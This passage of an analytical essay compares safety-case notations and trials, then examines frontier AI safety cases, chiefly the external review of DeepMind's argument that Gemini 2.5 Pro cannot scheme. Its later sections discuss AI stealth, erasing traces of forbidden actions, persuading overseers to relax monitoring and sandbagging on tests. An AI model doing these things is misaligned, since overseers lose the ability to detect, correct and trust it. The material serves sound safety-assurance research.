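GSN gained similar features in 2021, with version 3 of its standard. In its "dialectic extension", a reviewer draws a dashed arrow from a challenging goal or solution to any element or link in the diagram, and a cross marks whatever the challenge defeats. Somebody else can then challenge the challenge. A reviewer who accepts a claim and its evidence but doubts the connection between them can challenge the link. If several goals support the claim together, the reviewer has to challenge the strategy between them instead, adding one if the author left it out.

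GSN has no status between valid and defeated, and SCSC leave experts to judge how far a defeat spreads. In one of their examples, a claim rests on separate arguments about the product, the process and experience in the field. When one of these fails, SCSC consider the claim weaker but still valid. In Assurance 2.0 the claim would be unsupported, because even alternative arguments for the same claim are joined by "and". Bloomfield and colleagues point out that an author could otherwise choose to develop only one of them.

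SCSC's approach fits the way engineers usually think about independent evidence, but it also lets an author in a hurry decide that a defeat is harmless. SCSC suggests recording the reasons in the text accompanying the diagram, where an assessor can at least question them. The Assurance 2.0 rule gives the author less freedom, since somebody must refute the doubt, revise the case or accept the risk.

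Richard Hawkins, Patrick Graydon and colleagues had earlier proposed keeping such doubts out of the main argument. They used the main argument to show why the system is safe, and separate "confidence arguments" to justify belief in each of its links. Graydon later found this method, which uses no score, consistent with Bacon's idea. GSN now supports it with numbered markers on the links.

SCSC's example is an insulin pump whose safety argument relies on the design document. The patient may have altered the pump, so the document may not describe the pump in use. The confidence argument's claim is that this doubt is acceptable, since there are no reports of patients tampering with their pumps and the pump's own checks would probably detect it. The main diagram stays easy to read, but anyone who reads only that diagram will miss the doubt. The confidence argument is also a positive argument,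 so its author may again look only for support.

### A checklist of doubts

None of these rules helps anyone think of a doubt, but *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist. It sorts defeaters found in publications from 2004 to 2024 into seven categories, shown here with its examples for small drones.

| Category | Example |
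|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | "The battery won't fail if the battery works correctly" |
| Context | The pilot miscalculates the length of the flight |
| Validity of evidence | The wind tests did not include turbulence |
| Requirements | The interference detector cannot detect new forms of wireless communication |
| Structure | The transmitter is damaged and there is no backup |
| Adversary | Somebody jams the communications |
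| Uncertainty | An unforeseen phenomenon confuses the obstacle detector |

The list of fallacies could already help with the insulin pump. It includes "arguing from ignorance", treating a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it. The lack of tampering reports is reassuring only if somebody would have noticed tampering and reported it.

Few complete safety cases are public, so the taxonomy rests on six safety arguments from ten papers, including the researchers' own work on drones. The categories overlap, and nobody had tested them with users. Gohar and colleagues also warn that people may stop thinking of doubts outside the list. The "Uncertainty" category is supposed to cover such doubts, since it includes "unknown unknowns", but it does not help anyone find them.

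Several of the examples are failures of the drone or its pilot rather than flaws in an argument. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) cite Graydon's observation that researchers have redefined defeaters as hazards and failure conditions. They take this to suggest that a general search for defeaters may not replace safety analysis. The distinction is less sharp in Assurance 2.0, where a missing hazard makes a side-claim false and so is a flaw in the argument. Still, a team could list many component failures as defeaters without questioning any of the argument's inferences.

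### A standard record for each doubt

*Defeater Cards* found that several published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work". Its standard record has questions under the headings what, why, who, when, where and how. The questions come from 16 criteria that the researchers derived from 46 papers.

One of their cards concerns a drone that combines radio, radar and camera data to avoid other aircraft. The safety argument depended on several sensors being more reliable than one. In some conditions the sensors gave conflicting data, and the drone alternated between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The card records where the problem appeared, the assumption behind the doubt and the remaining risk of missing an aircraft.

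With these details in one place, a reader can also check them against each other. The proposed remedy, keeping the camera from pointing too close to the sun, might prevent glare, but the card also lists radar clutter and partly hidden obstacles as causes, and the remedy would not affect those. The card also lists a delay of more than 1.5 seconds as a violation of a two-second limit. A delay just over 1.5 seconds breaks that limit only if the drone normally takes at least half a second to respond, and the card does not give the normal response time.

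A card has about two dozen entries, so 200 open doubts would mean writing and updating nearly 5,000 entries. The researchers recommend starting with systems that change often and have different teams building and maintaining them. They have not yet tested the cards with users.

### Doubts from language models

The cards have a place to record whether a person or a program raised the doubt, since language models can now suggest defeaters. According to *LLMs as Judges*, most research on this uses eliminative argumentation.

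In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on a safety case for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, and on part of a safety case for a drone's battery. They gave the model one claim at a time, with no description of the system, and compared the defeaters it produced with 123 from human analysts. The model fully matched more than half of the analysts' defeaters, partly matched more than a third, and missed 17.

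Some of the missed defeaters questioned an assumption hidden in the claim. For a claim at CERN about the loss of a 10 MHz signal, the analysts had asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, but the model did not generate this doubt. When the researchers requested more doubts about the drone, the model generated five reasonable ones that the analysts had missed, including attacks by birds.

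The model also made redundant and far-fetched suggestions, such as doubts about the budget. The paper gives no figure for these, so it is hard to tell how many suggestions an analyst would have to read to find a useful one. GPT-3.5 is also far weaker than current models, so its mistakes are a poor guide to what they would miss.

Somebody still has to decide which suggestions are good, and experts disagree. Rohlinger and colleagues analysed two safety experts' ratings of 171 defeaters that a language model had generated for the CERN system and for a car's adaptive cruise control. The experts scored how well each defeater explained what was wrong, where, and why. On the "why" part of the cruise control defeaters, they gave the same score in 42 of 75 cases (56%), while chance alone would have produced 57%, given how often each expert used each score. Both gave the top score to at least 50 of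 the 75 reasons, so they agreed that most were good but hardly agreed on which ones. They agreed more often than chance on the other parts, but never strongly.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program on the defeaters that the two experts had scored alike. It reached an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 means perfect agreement with the experts. It could filter out badly written suggestions. However, it learned from cases on which the experts agreed, and the difficult cases are those on which they differ. The experts' scores measure how clearly a doubt is expressed, and a clear doubt may still be unimportant.

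One of the program's inputs, used as a sign of relevance, is how closely a defeater's wording resembles the rest of the safety case. This could count against a doubt about something the case never mentions, such as the control system's fourth hazard, in which a software update leaves both protection systems switched off.

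## What trials and industrial use show about the notations

No published experiment appears to have given safety assessors the same argument as prose, as a tree and as a list of doubts, and counted the mistakes they found in each. The available evidence is less direct. A few organisations have described what happened when they adopted eliminative argumentation, two reviewers have searched real safety cases for fallacies, and psychologists have tested how well students remember arguments presented as text or as diagrams.

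### Seven assurance cases at BlackBerry QNX

BlackBerry QNX prepared assurance cases for the same operating system in 2010, every year from 2012 to 2016, and in 2018. Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, explains that the company wrote each of the first six arguments twice, once in GSN for the external auditors, who expected that format, and once as a Bayesian belief network to convince its own safety engineers.

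The engineers wanted the second version because GSN gave them few ways to express doubt. Suppose the claim is that the programmers are competent, and the evidence is their training records. Nobody disputes that they attended the courses, but the teacher may have been giving the course for the first time, it may have covered C when the programmers use C++, or it may have taken place two years ago. In the Bayesian network, the engineers could lower their confidence for such reasons and give some evidence more weight than the rest.

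The auditors were satisfied with all six cases. The product received certificates for integrity level 3 under the IEC's standard and, from 2013, for the highest level under ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for cars.

For the 2018 case, QNX kept GSN but added the three kinds of defeater from eliminative argumentation, and dropped the Bayesian network. The team found more than twenty procedural and technical problems that the earlier cases had missed. It fixed the trivial ones immediately. Others would take time to fix and led to thirteen "concession requests" to the certification body, TÜV Rheinland. In each request, the company admits that it does not fully comply with a paragraph of the standard, presents a plan to correct this, and promises regular updates.

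Hobbs describes three of the problems. The first concerned static analysis. QNX's programmers must publish the analysis results whenever they submit a code change for review, and must justify any new warning. For the earlier cases, the safety engineers had asked whether people followed this process. The programmers said they did, and an audit of randomly chosen reviews supported this. In 2018 the engineers instead asked whether anyone could think of an occasion when the process was not followed. Some programmers then mentioned something that had bothered them for a while. They always published results for the first version of a change, but not always for a version corrected at the reviewers' request. The code that entered the product could therefore differ from the code whose results the reviewers had seen.

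The second problem was with a document that QNX periodically sends to customers, listing bugs that might affect safety and ways to work around them. The team deliberately raised doubts about whether the document was complete, accurate and punctual. It could not immediately dismiss the doubt about punctuality, and an investigation found that the company had not always sent the document on schedule. QNX now measures punctuality in its quarterly quality review.

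The third concerned fault injection, in which engineers introduce errors into the core of the operating system to see how it responds. The team asked whether the tests injected errors often enough, targeted the most important data, and used errors that resembled the random ones that occur in the field. The last doubt, an undercutting defeater, proved justified, and QNX has since made the tests more realistic.

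### What else changed at QNX

The six earlier cases make this stronger evidence than a single success would be. Professionals had prepared them, auditors had accepted them, and the company had repeatedly examined the same product without finding these problems.

But Hobbs was reporting on his own employer and a method he favours. No second team prepared the 2018 case in the old way, so nobody knows how many of the problems another ordinary review would have found. People trying a new method may also search harder than people repeating a familiar exercise. Hobbs writes that the engineers raised many possible problems and eliminated most of them, but he doesn't say how many they raised or how long this took. He doesn't rank the twenty problems by severity, and he grants that the lapse in static analysis might not matter much in itself.

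The largest difficulty in crediting the notation is that QNX also changed its interview question, from "Do you follow this process?" to "Can you think of a time when you didn't?" Programmers are likely to just say yes to the first question, but the second lets them mention a small worry without seeming to accuse anyone. An engineer writing an essay or an ordinary GSN tree could ask the second question just as easily, and the programmers would probably have given the same answer. Hobbs himself points out that audits could have found all three problems without eliminative argumentation, although they had not.

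The notation may still have helped, because engineers who must write down a reason to doubt each claim have to ask somebody for reasons. When filling in a GSN tree, they can stop once they get a reassuring answer. The fault-injection problem is better evidence for this than the other two, because finding it required somebody to question the step from good test results to the conclusion. QNX's experience can't show how much of the improvement came from having to write down doubts and how much from better interviewing.

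QNX also saved much work by writing one case instead of two. That saving came from dropping the Bayesian network, so it does not show that doubts are quick to write. Hobbs still uses numerical methods. In *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2026) calculate confidence in a safety argument to find where more evidence would help most. They also note that trees in general do not show how a single factor can undermine several branches. In the control system, for example, one careless analyst could have produced the fault trees for both H2 and H3.

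### Ten risks at the Large Hadron Collider

The most detailed public example of eliminative argumentation covers the protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The system detects particles straying from their path and must remove the beams from the ring within 400 microseconds of the start of a dangerous loss of particles. *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*, by Millet, Diemert and colleagues, describes the argument, which has 509 nodes, including 146 claims and 105 defeaters. Four safety engineers with no prior knowledge of the system spent about 92 working days on it over three months.

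Ten of the 105 defeaters exposed risks that nobody had mitigated, and CERN's experts confirmed all ten. Newcomers found these risks even though skilled people had worked on the protection system for more than a decade. The risks were in the system itself, while two of the three problems that Hobbs describes were lapses in procedure. The engineers averaged nine days of work per confirmed risk, which seems worthwhile if any of the ten could have damaged the collider. Millet and colleagues do not describe the ten or say how serious they were.

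It is less clear that the notation deserves the credit. One claim in the argument is that a subsystem passes on the loss of its "safe to continue" signal in under 100 microseconds. The four defeaters below it are foreseeable failures that could block or delay the message. Engineers have long used ordinary hazard analysis to look for such failures, and four fresh engineers with 92 days might have found the same ten risks that way. Nobody has tested this by writing the same argument in plain GSN.

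Critical Systems Labs, the Canadian firm that led this work, has also used eliminative argumentation on other systems. Simon Diemert and Jeffrey Joyce described the firm's experience in a 2020 report, which Millet and colleagues cite when they say that unresolved doubts help explain risks to managers, regulators and customers. Diemert adds that, at least once, doubts that came up while his team was preparing an assurance case delayed the deployment of high-risk infrastructure. He does not name the project or say what the doubts were. By contrast, the customer accepted the Nimrod's safety case with many risks unresolved.

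The air traffic control example from Diemert and colleagues covers only part of a safety case. They chose it to illustrate a way of grading confidence, so it shows that engineers can apply the method to a real system, but not that they find more problems by using it.

These engineers have also altered the method. In the original version by Goodenough and colleagues, a claim could not rest directly on narrower claims, because a doubt had to come between them. Diemert and colleagues allow this because complex claims are easier to argue in parts. QNX likewise added doubts to GSN instead of replacing it. The industry reports therefore mostly cover trees of claims with doubts attached, and they provide little evidence about arguments built from doubts alone.

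### What practitioners report

For his dissertation, Diemert interviewed 19 people who had prepared or reviewed assurance cases, with an average of 16 years' experience in the field. Fifteen had used GSN, thirteen prose, six CAE and five the notation of eliminative argumentation. Twelve had used defeaters to raise doubts, so at least seven must have done so without that notation.

The interviewees generally found defeaters valuable. One said that when their organisation first used the technique, it discovered "something like 25 problems that we had not seen previously". This closely resembles Hobbs's account of QNX, and because the interviews are anonymous, readers cannot tell whether it describes a separate case.

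Besides not knowing when to stop, the interviewees disagreed about what to do with a doubt after resolving it. Some left it in the argument to show that somebody had considered the problem. Others had found that readers unfamiliar with the technique criticised the system for it. Some interviewees also found it hard to decide whether to write a point as a claim or as a defeater, since a small change of wording turns one into the other.

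All 19 relied on some form of peer review, though one admitted trusting it more than was comfortable. Only five described a systematic review in which someone checks whether the premises of each step justify its conclusion. Displaying every step in a notation is of limited use if reviewers mostly check the wording.

Diemert found his interviewees through professional contacts and works at Critical Systems Labs, so people who like eliminative argumentation may be overrepresented. He reviews five earlier studies of practitioners, all of which used interviews or questionnaires, with 9 to 52 participants each. These studies are good evidence of what engineers use and complain about, but opinions about a notation are weaker evidence than a count of the errors it helped people find.

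### Fallacies in three real safety cases

One study, *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006), did count errors in three public safety cases. Two of the researchers read the cases independently and marked all the reasoning they considered faulty, then compared their results and agreed on a final list.

Two of the cases came from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. One supported a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft, and the other explored how to argue for the safety of Europe's whole airspace. Both documents consisted largely of prose, but the reviewers read only the parts in GSN. The third case concerned a store for radioactive waste in a Swiss clay formation and used prose with bullet points.

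| | Aircraft separation | Whole airspace | Waste store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form reviewed | 9 pages of GSN | 2 pages of GSN | 22 pages of bulleted prose |
| Fallacies marked by reviewer A | 15 | 10 | 2 |
| Fallacies marked by reviewer B | 18 | 8 | 0 |
| Marked by both | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 29 | 14 | 2 |

Reviewer A had marked a third fallacy in the prose case, but both reviewers later agreed that the reasoning was valid. They found this case the most compelling of the three. The two remaining fallacies were omissions. The authors had relied on a panel of experts to choose which uncertain scenarios to study, but did not mention the scenarios the panel rejected. They also said they had treated uncertainties cautiously, but gave no evidence of this.

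The prose case had far fewer fallacies, with two in 22 pages against 43 in eleven pages of GSN, but repetition inflates the GSN count. In the aircraft separation case, 15 of the 29 fallacies were the same faulty inference. Counting it once reduces that case's total to 15.

The three cases also differed in author and subject as well as notation, and the Eurocontrol cases were preliminary. The reviewers read only the GSN, so they may have missed reasons given in the surrounding prose.

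The GSN cases may also have done worse because GSN makes fallacies easier to see. One claim in the aircraft separation case was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three of the four statements meant to support it were only that somebody had specified various aspects of the training. Those three might have passed as background in a paragraph, but in a diagram each has an arrow to a claim it does not support. Nobody had planted the fallacies, so there is no way to know how many each case contained, and a low count could mean either a sound argument or well-hidden mistakes.

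The study is more informative about reviewers. In the whole-airspace case, Reviewer A marked ten fallacies and Reviewer B marked eight, but only four were the same. Biologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the number of fish in a pond, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If the reviewers had searched independently and all the fallacies were equally easy to spot, the estimate would be 10 × 8 / 4 = 20 fallacies, including six that neither reviewer noticed. Those assumptions are doubtful, but the low agreement suggests that a second reader can find many fallacies the first missed, in any notation. B added four fallacies to A's ten in this case and fourteen to A's fifteen in the other GSN case, but A had deliberately stopped marking the repeated inference there.

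Both reviewers noticed the most serious gap in the whole-airspace argument. The claim that the whole airspace was safe was based on separate analyses of each region, which left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. Assurance 2.0 would require a side-claim about this kind of interaction.

Greenwell and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist of 33 fallacies and planned controlled trials with students and professional engineers. Participants would have looked for fallacious arguments with or without the checklist, so the trials would have tested the checklist, not the notation.

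### Students reading text and diagrams

The psychologists Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart ran three controlled experiments for *An examination of the effects of argument mapping* (2013). They compared reading or drawing an argument map, a diagram of an argument's main statements and how they are related, with reading a text, summarising it, or turning it into a hierarchical outline. Students who read or drew maps remembered significantly more of the argument immediately afterwards.

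*The Evaluation of Argument Mapping as a Learning Tool* reports four experiments with similar results. Students had better immediate recall after reading a map than after reading text, whatever the topic, wherever they worked and whether or not the map used colour. Students who built either a map or a hierarchical outline also did better than another group that studied actively. An outline is still text, so part of the benefit may come from making the structure explicit rather than from boxes and arrows. If so, Holloway's numbered outline of the control-system argument might help readers about as much as a GSN tree.

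Even a clear improvement in recall would be only weak evidence about safety assessment. An assessor has the document open and does not need to memorise it. A student could recite the whole control-system argument, including that the developers had dealt with H1, H2 and H3, without wondering about a fourth hazard. Memory matters more in a long safety case, where an assessor who remembers a statement from page 20 may notice that page 300 contradicts it. Assessors also know the subject, which helps them spot false statements that a student would miss.

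One experiment did use safety cases. Before his account of QNX, Hobbs tested whether the notation affects the structure of the arguments people write. He later cited the result as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias, because its user sets out to find an argument that the system is safe. The result supports the worry about how people write safety cases in GSN, but it does not show whether assessors then overlook more mistakes.

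Some people doubt that trained assessors are biased. In the mailing-list discussion that White took part in, a teacher who had taught logic for decades wrote that students showed no systematic confirmation bias once they had learned to judge arguments. He reported the same of the six to twelve professional assessors he had worked with. These personal impressions are weak evidence, since a teacher can easily miss a bias he shares.

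### Changing the process instead

Richard Hawkins of the University of York thinks the search for a better notation is misdirected. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, he argues that existing notations already provide everything engineers need, and that bad practice causes most poor safety cases. He lists three faults: confirmation bias, writing the safety case after the design is finished, and treating the case as paperwork. A new notation would not fix the second fault, because a doubt raised after the design is finished comes too late to change the design cheaply, however the author records it.

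His method has six stages. The author drafts part of the argument (stage 1), identifies possible challenges to it (stage 2), decides how to address them (stage 3) and does so (stage 4). An independent reviewer then examines the case (stage 5), and somebody keeps it up to date while the system is in use (stage 6). The author must complete stages 2 to 4 for each level of the argument before starting the next.

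Hawkins illustrates this with an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the three claims below it cover low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Ordinarily, the author would now look for evidence for each of the three. In Hawkins's method, the author first looks for flaws in the argument so far, such as a missing hazard. Adding a hazard at that point means adding one box, and the designers may still be able to change the pump.

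Much of the evidence from QNX fits this view, since a better question can improve a case in any notation. Diemert's interviews fit it too, because most interviewees who used defeaters had never used the notation designed for defeaters. But the insulin pump is only an illustration, and Hawkins reports no trial in which teams using his method found more problems than other teams. His method also has much in common with eliminative argumentation, since both require the author to look for doubts and answer them. However, an ordinary GSN tree, unlike a confidence map, would look the same if the author skipped stage 2, so a reviewer would have to ask for separate records of the challenges.

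### An experiment that could separate the two

Researchers could test the notation and the question separately by asking engineers to prepare a safety case for a system with a known flaw, such as the shared defect in the control system's valves. Half the engineers would use plain GSN and half eliminative argumentation. Within each half, some would ask the designers "Have you dealt with the hazards?" and the others would ask "How could this still go wrong?" If the second question helped equally in both notations, and the notation made no difference among engineers who asked the same question, Hawkins would be right. Repeating the test on a system without the flaw would show how much time each group wasted on unfounded doubts.

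Such an experiment would need many participants, even to detect a large improvement. If half the engineers would find the flaw using GSN and 70% would find it using eliminative argumentation, researchers would need about 93 engineers for each notation, or 186 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need fewer if each engineer worked on several systems, but preparing even a small case takes days, and the people who do this work are few and busy. Diemert conducted 19 interviews, more than in any of the earlier interview studies he reviewed.

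## Prose, trees and recorded doubts in safety cases for frontier AI

Unlisted hazards are a bigger problem for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) than for a pair of valves. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that safety cases in aviation and nuclear power depend on stable designs and known ways of failing, whereas developers discover what an AI model can do only after training it. Developers and researchers have used the older notations anyway. Anthropic argues in prose, Google DeepMind has published an argument with a CAE diagram, and researchers at York have sketched one in GSN.

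### Risk reports in prose

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a risk report every three to six months. The August 2026 edition has 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In his commentary on that edition, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz found almost all of the material meaningfully new, so Haddon-Cave's complaint about padding may not apply to it.

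The prose has some explicit structure. The part about sabotage in the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has headings such as "Claim 1: Prior expectations" and "Claim 2: Alignment assessment". These are topics, which cannot be true or false. A lower-level heading that rules out "dangerous coherent misaligned goals" is closer to a claim that an assessor could reject. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about Claude Mythos Preview, describes the threat and the specific pathways to harm before the evidence. One of its headings covers "Goodharting", in which a measure stops being reliable because people have optimised for it. In eliminative argumentation, this would be an undermining defeater.

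Anthropic states its conclusions as verbal grades. Its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made Anthropic less certain. The change in grade shows that confidence fell, but not by how much.

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's arguments since its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It receives unpublished material and restates Anthropic's case in a synopsis before judging it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged both the adequacy of the information and the rigour of the analysis. Writing a synopsis is partly like drawing a tree, because the reviewers have to decide which statements are meant to support which.

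Reviewers can find serious gaps this way. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

METR has also questioned the methodology of an Anthropic risk report while agreeing that the risk was low, as Mowshowitz summarizes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In a separate report in November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic redacted much of that report, and the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder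 to check, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Presenting the argument as a tree would not have solved this problem, because outsiders still could not have read the evidence beneath the claims.

### A CAE template and a GSN sketch

In 2024, researchers including some from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published a CAE template for a cyber "inability argument". An inability argument tries to show that a model cannot cause a certain kind of harm, so that nobody has to rely on its good behaviour. The top of the template, as described in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, has three claims, given here in shortened wording:

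```
C1.1  Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable
      cyber risk
      C2.1  It would not help attackers who use conventional
            cyberattacks, even without safeguards
      C2.2  It poses no risk of novel cyberattacks
```

Every cyberattack is either conventional or novel, so this decomposition is complete by definition. But the difficulty remains in C2.2, because nobody can list attacks that haven't been invented.

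*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* expands the novel branch with a claim that the developer can detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days. This allows one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for the shutdown. An attack could cause damage within that week, so the claim would support "limited risk" better than "no risk".

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) sketch a safety argument in GSN. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below it are two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals, and the ability to help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each event has separate goals for what the developers do during development, at deployment and afterwards. The paper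 describes the two events as examples among many, so even completing both branches would not establish the top goal.

### DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot scheme

DeepMind's safety case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It dates from 2025 and covers Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, so its test results say little about current AI. It is still useful for comparing notations, because six outside reviewers worked through it and described what each stage of their work found. They are Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, whose account gives the argument in roughly this form:

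```
C1  Even a misaligned model could not cause severe harm in
    this deployment
    C1.1  To cause severe harm, the model would need both
          top human-level stealth and basic situational
          awareness
    C1.2  The model lacks at least one of these abilities
          It lacks top human-level stealth
              (evidence: five kinds of test)
          It lacks basic situational awareness
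              (evidence: eleven tests)
```

Stealth is a model's ability to act without its overseers noticing. A model's situational awareness includes knowing facts about language models and the setting it is running in, using those facts to achieve something, and looking for more. One stealth test checks whether the model can do something forbidden and then remove the traces. In most of the awareness tests, the model has to realise that it can finish a task only by changing a configuration file.

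DeepMind bases its stealth requirement on a comparison between AI systems and employees. It argues that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and that overseers will watch AI systems at least as closely. To cause such harm, a model would therefore have to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans.

Let H stand for severe harm, S for stealth and A for situational awareness:

H → (S ∧ A)

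¬S ∨ ¬A

Therefore ¬H.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. This argument doesn't require the long list of hazards that the control system needed. If every route to severe harm requires the same two abilities, a developer can test for those abilities instead.

### The review and its unstructured first reading

The six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months, or about four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end. One reviewer, Robin Bloomfield, helped invent Assurance 2.0, the method they applied.

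They first read the safety case independently and wrote down their doubts. They called this reading "unstructured", but they had studied CAE and Assurance 2.0 the week before, so they already knew about missing side-claims and unresolved defeaters.

The reviewers saw straight away that the case was incomplete. Their combined notes already contained many of the concerns they later worked out in detail. How easily a reviewer found problems depended on that reviewer's experience with AI, AI testing and safety assurance.

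At the end, the reviewers went back to these notes and found four significant doubts that the structured stages had not developed:

- The case asks whether the model can scheme, but not how likely it is to try.
- It treats the ability to scheme as all or nothing, though a model might have it in part.
- A model does not need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
- The case mixes an argument that the model is unable to cause harm with one that people will stop it.

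At least two of these four early doubts are about the argument's overall approach, which may be why people checking individual boxes and arrows did not pursue them. The reviewers did not publish their other early doubts, so outsiders cannot count how many of the later findings were new, but the appendices show what each later stage produced.

| Stage | What it added |
|---|---|
| Check against the rules of CAE | Undefined terms, missing side-claims, and evidence with no argument connecting it to a claim |
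| Model of the whole system | DeepMind tested the language model, which is one of eleven components |
| Analysis of routes to harm | Routes that require neither stealth nor situational awareness |
| Search for defeaters in each branch | A list of 20 doubts, ten of which DeepMind had already noted |
| Weighing of the evidence | A judgement of how strongly the tests support each claim |
| Counter-cases | Three arguments that the case does not justify its conclusion |

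DeepMind was open about ten doubts, including that it had few human results to compare with the model's and that an AI might act too fast for its overseers. It still expected the case to hold in the near future, but did not explain why the remaining risks were acceptable. In Assurance 2.0, those ten doubts alone would have left the top claim unsupported.

Several of the ten new doubts concern the system around the model. Someone may describe the setting in the model's prompt, or the surrounding software may split a harmful action into harmless-looking steps. The model would then need less awareness and less stealth than DeepMind assumed. The reviewers' system model, which includes memory, tools, monitors and human roles, makes such doubts easier to see, whatever notation the argument uses.

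Another problem was that the top claim was worded less carefully in the diagram than in the text. DeepMind's abstract calls the models "almost certainly incapable" of the harm, and the paper repeatedly limits the argument to severe harm through scheming. The top box of the diagram contains neither qualification. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had made this claim broad on purpose, because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm of any kind. Even so, someone who looked only at the diagram would have seen a stronger claim than the evidence could support.

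### Whether lacking one ability is enough

The reviewers objected to the "or" in C1.2 because they thought a model with only one of the abilities might still cause severe harm. A stealthy model without situational awareness could get the information it needed from its prompt, and a model with situational awareness but no stealth could persuade employees to relax their oversight. The reviewers recommended requiring DeepMind to show that the model lacks both abilities.

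Logically, the "or" is harmless if severe harm really requires both abilities. The reviewers' examples attack C1.1, the premise that says so. If either ability is enough, the premises have to change:

H → (S ∨ A)

¬S ∧ ¬A

The conclusion is the same, but the second premise is now harder to support. Suppose the developers are 80% confident that the model lacks stealth and 80% confident that it lacks situational awareness, and that the judgements are independent. They can then be 96% confident that it lacks at least one ability, but only 64% confident that it lacks both. The 96% would be too high if a single cause, such as a model deliberately failing its tests, could make both judgements wrong.

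Showing that both abilities are absent would still not be enough to support the top claim. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, an engineer gives a coding agent access to systems close to live services. The agent changes a setting, and the change passes automated checks and human review. Under normal variations in load, the new setting brings down cloud services that airlines and hospitals use. The only ability the reviewers list as necessary for this is writing and modifying code. DeepMind would have to restrict the top claim to scheming or add an argument about accidents.

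### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The reviewers looked for cases in which humans under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm, and described two in detail. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and, by one estimate, cost the UK economy up to £2.3 billion. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop a change to an important system, so the harm did not require exceptional stealth.

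The CrowdStrike outage is a better counterexample than Knight Capital's loss. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold for financial damage at more than $1 billion from a single incident. Knight Capital lost less than half of that.

Both incidents were also accidents. They refute the literal claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, but DeepMind needed that claim to estimate how stealthy a saboteur would have to be. Unlike someone who makes a mistake, a saboteur has to find a very damaging change and hide its purpose from the people who approve it. Still, the CrowdStrike outage shows that ordinary checks can let a very damaging change through, and a saboteur's change could look like the same kind of mistake. In an appendix, the reviewers also mention the Société Générale case, in which a trader deliberately hid his positions.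 That case is closer to what DeepMind had in mind and deserved more discussion.

### Weighing the tests

Two of the reviewers used confirmation theory to weigh DeepMind's test results. They did not publish numbers, because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the two abilities in these tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack them in deployment.

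The two reviewers found the exercise valuable because it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but they said the outputs "were not directly useful". They recommend the exercise only if time permits. Their examination of the individual tests did find problems that the team used later. Nine of the eleven awareness tests involve the same trick with a configuration file, so there are only about three distinct tests. Only two of the five kinds of stealth test gave meaningful support to DeepMind's claim.

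Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly, makes such evidence weaker still. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without stealth fails the tests with probability 0.95, and a stealthy model that does its best fails with probability 0.05. A failure then multiplies the odds that the model lacks stealth by 19. But if half of all stealthy models would sandbag and fail as often as a model without stealth, a stealthy model fails with probability 0.50, and a failure multiplies the odds by only 1.9. The engineers in the earlier examples did not have this problem, because a valve cannot fail a test on purpose. DeepMind noted the possibility of sandbagging but did not argue that it could be ruled out.

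### Three counter-cases

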